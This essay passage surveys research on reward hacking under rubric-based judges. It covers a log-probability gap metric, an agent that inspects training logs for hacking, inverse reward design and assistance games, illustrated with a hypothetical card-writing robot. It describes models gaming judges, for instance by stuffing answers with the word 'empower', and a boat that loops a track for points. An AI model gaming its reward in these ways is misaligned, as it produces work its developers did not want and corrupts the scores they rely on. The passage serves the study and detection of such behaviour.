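Independent checks also cost money, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. They show the model the rubric and collect ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each answer when the rubric is there and when it isn't, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words):

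gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If a token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, its gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if given the rubric. If the model drifts towards tricks that its judge happens to reward, its writing presumably becomes less like what it would write with the rubric, and the gap widens.

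In four training runs, the gap followed the panel's marks closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training score kept climbing almost to the end. The gap's peak came within 100 steps of the panel's in every run. That margin is helpful but imprecise, given that the weakly judged medical model did best on HealthBench at step 200.

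The gap measures closeness to writing that follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. The gap was still improving at the end of training with the strong judge, but judges without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

Wang and colleagues look for reward hacking in the training logs instead. They built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores from different stages of a run, but has no access to the clean score or the planted bias. The agent compares early answers with late ones and guesses what the model has started doing to raise its score. It then writes small programs to count that behavior and searches for the training step at which it became much more common.

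The better of two versions found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the format bias, which spread gradually and had no sharp beginning. Simpler monitors, which looked at three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. General coding agents based on Claude also found it in all six but estimated the starting step less accurately.

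The agent identifies the suspicious behavior, such as stuffing answers with the word "empower", so developers know what to fix. But every run used the same small model and had a single planted bias, and the agent analyzed the runs after they had finished. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Learning the goal from people

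A different approach is to treat the written goal as evidence about what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue that a system should interpret a reward in the context in which its designers wrote it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward with clear weather in mind. That reward reveals little about what they would want in other conditions.

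Suppose Turry's arm could write at most 500 cards a day when the engineers asked for as many as possible. In the lab, that request leads to the same behaviour whether they want unlimited cards or only 500 a day. The calculation is

chance of a goal, given the request ∝ chance of the request, given the goal × chance of the goal beforehand

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The request is equally likely under both goals, so it does nothing to favour one over the other. When Turry later has the means to cover a field in cards, it still has no evidence that anyone wants this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this kind of inference with cautious planning, and a cautious Turry would carry on writing 500.

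The inference assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out, that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good results, judged by their true goal, in the environment they had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that this assumption often fails. The Coast Runners boat circled on the same track its designers were using, so a system that relied on the assumption would conclude that they wanted the boat to circle.

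Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore use people's preferences to correct the stated reward. A person compares the system's behaviour under that reward with the behaviour of a safer reference system and picks the better one. The method learns a correction from these choices, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that people reject, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the experiments, however, the preferences came from a formula rather than from people. A real person looking through a single camera might still have preferred the robot hand that only hovered.

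In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning about the goal while it works. Only the person knows the goal at the start, but both do well only if they achieve it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that the machine gains nothing by deceiving the person, because its success depends on the hidden goal and not on the person's feedback. The paper tests this approach in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant has to help build a structure without knowing beforehand what it is.

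To learn from what people do, the machine needs a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* notes that the models in earlier work can differ greatly from real behaviour. A bad model may be worse than uncertainty. If Turry takes an engineer's silence as approval when the engineer has gone home, it will become more confident in the wrong goal and less likely to ask.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out that the calculations are a further obstacle, since solving an assistance game exactly while it is under way is usually infeasible. They identify a class of games that a machine can solve, because the person deliberately acts in a way that reveals the goal and the machine expects this. For example, someone who wants a tower might start with a block that would be useless in a wall. A machine that only checks which goals fit the person's actions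 can get stuck when the same first move suits two goals. They demonstrate their approach on a simple block-building task.

In Minecraft, the training program can also compare the building with the intended structure, so it can calculate the reward that the assistant can't see. No program contains the hidden goal for a thank-you note, so Robotica's training would need yet another proxy for it.

### Qualities nobody thought to name

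Suppose Robotica writes accurate, friendly cards that people reply to, and only as many as clients order. After some years, most people have learned that a handwritten envelope usually comes from a machine, and they begin throwing away letters from their relatives.

A handwritten letter used to be a sign that somebody had taken trouble over it. Nobody at Robotica would have thought to put that in a rubric, and the models that attack and repair rubrics would probably not have added it. A learning machine's candidate goals wouldn't include it unless the designers had provided a feature for it. Counting replies wouldn't help either, because the loss falls on letters that other people send.

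Broad questions give people some chance of noticing such a loss. The judges who had no rubric listing specific faults could still tell that the medical answers had got worse. But they could read the answers, and the researchers had chosen in advance which general qualities to ask about, such as relevance and conciseness.
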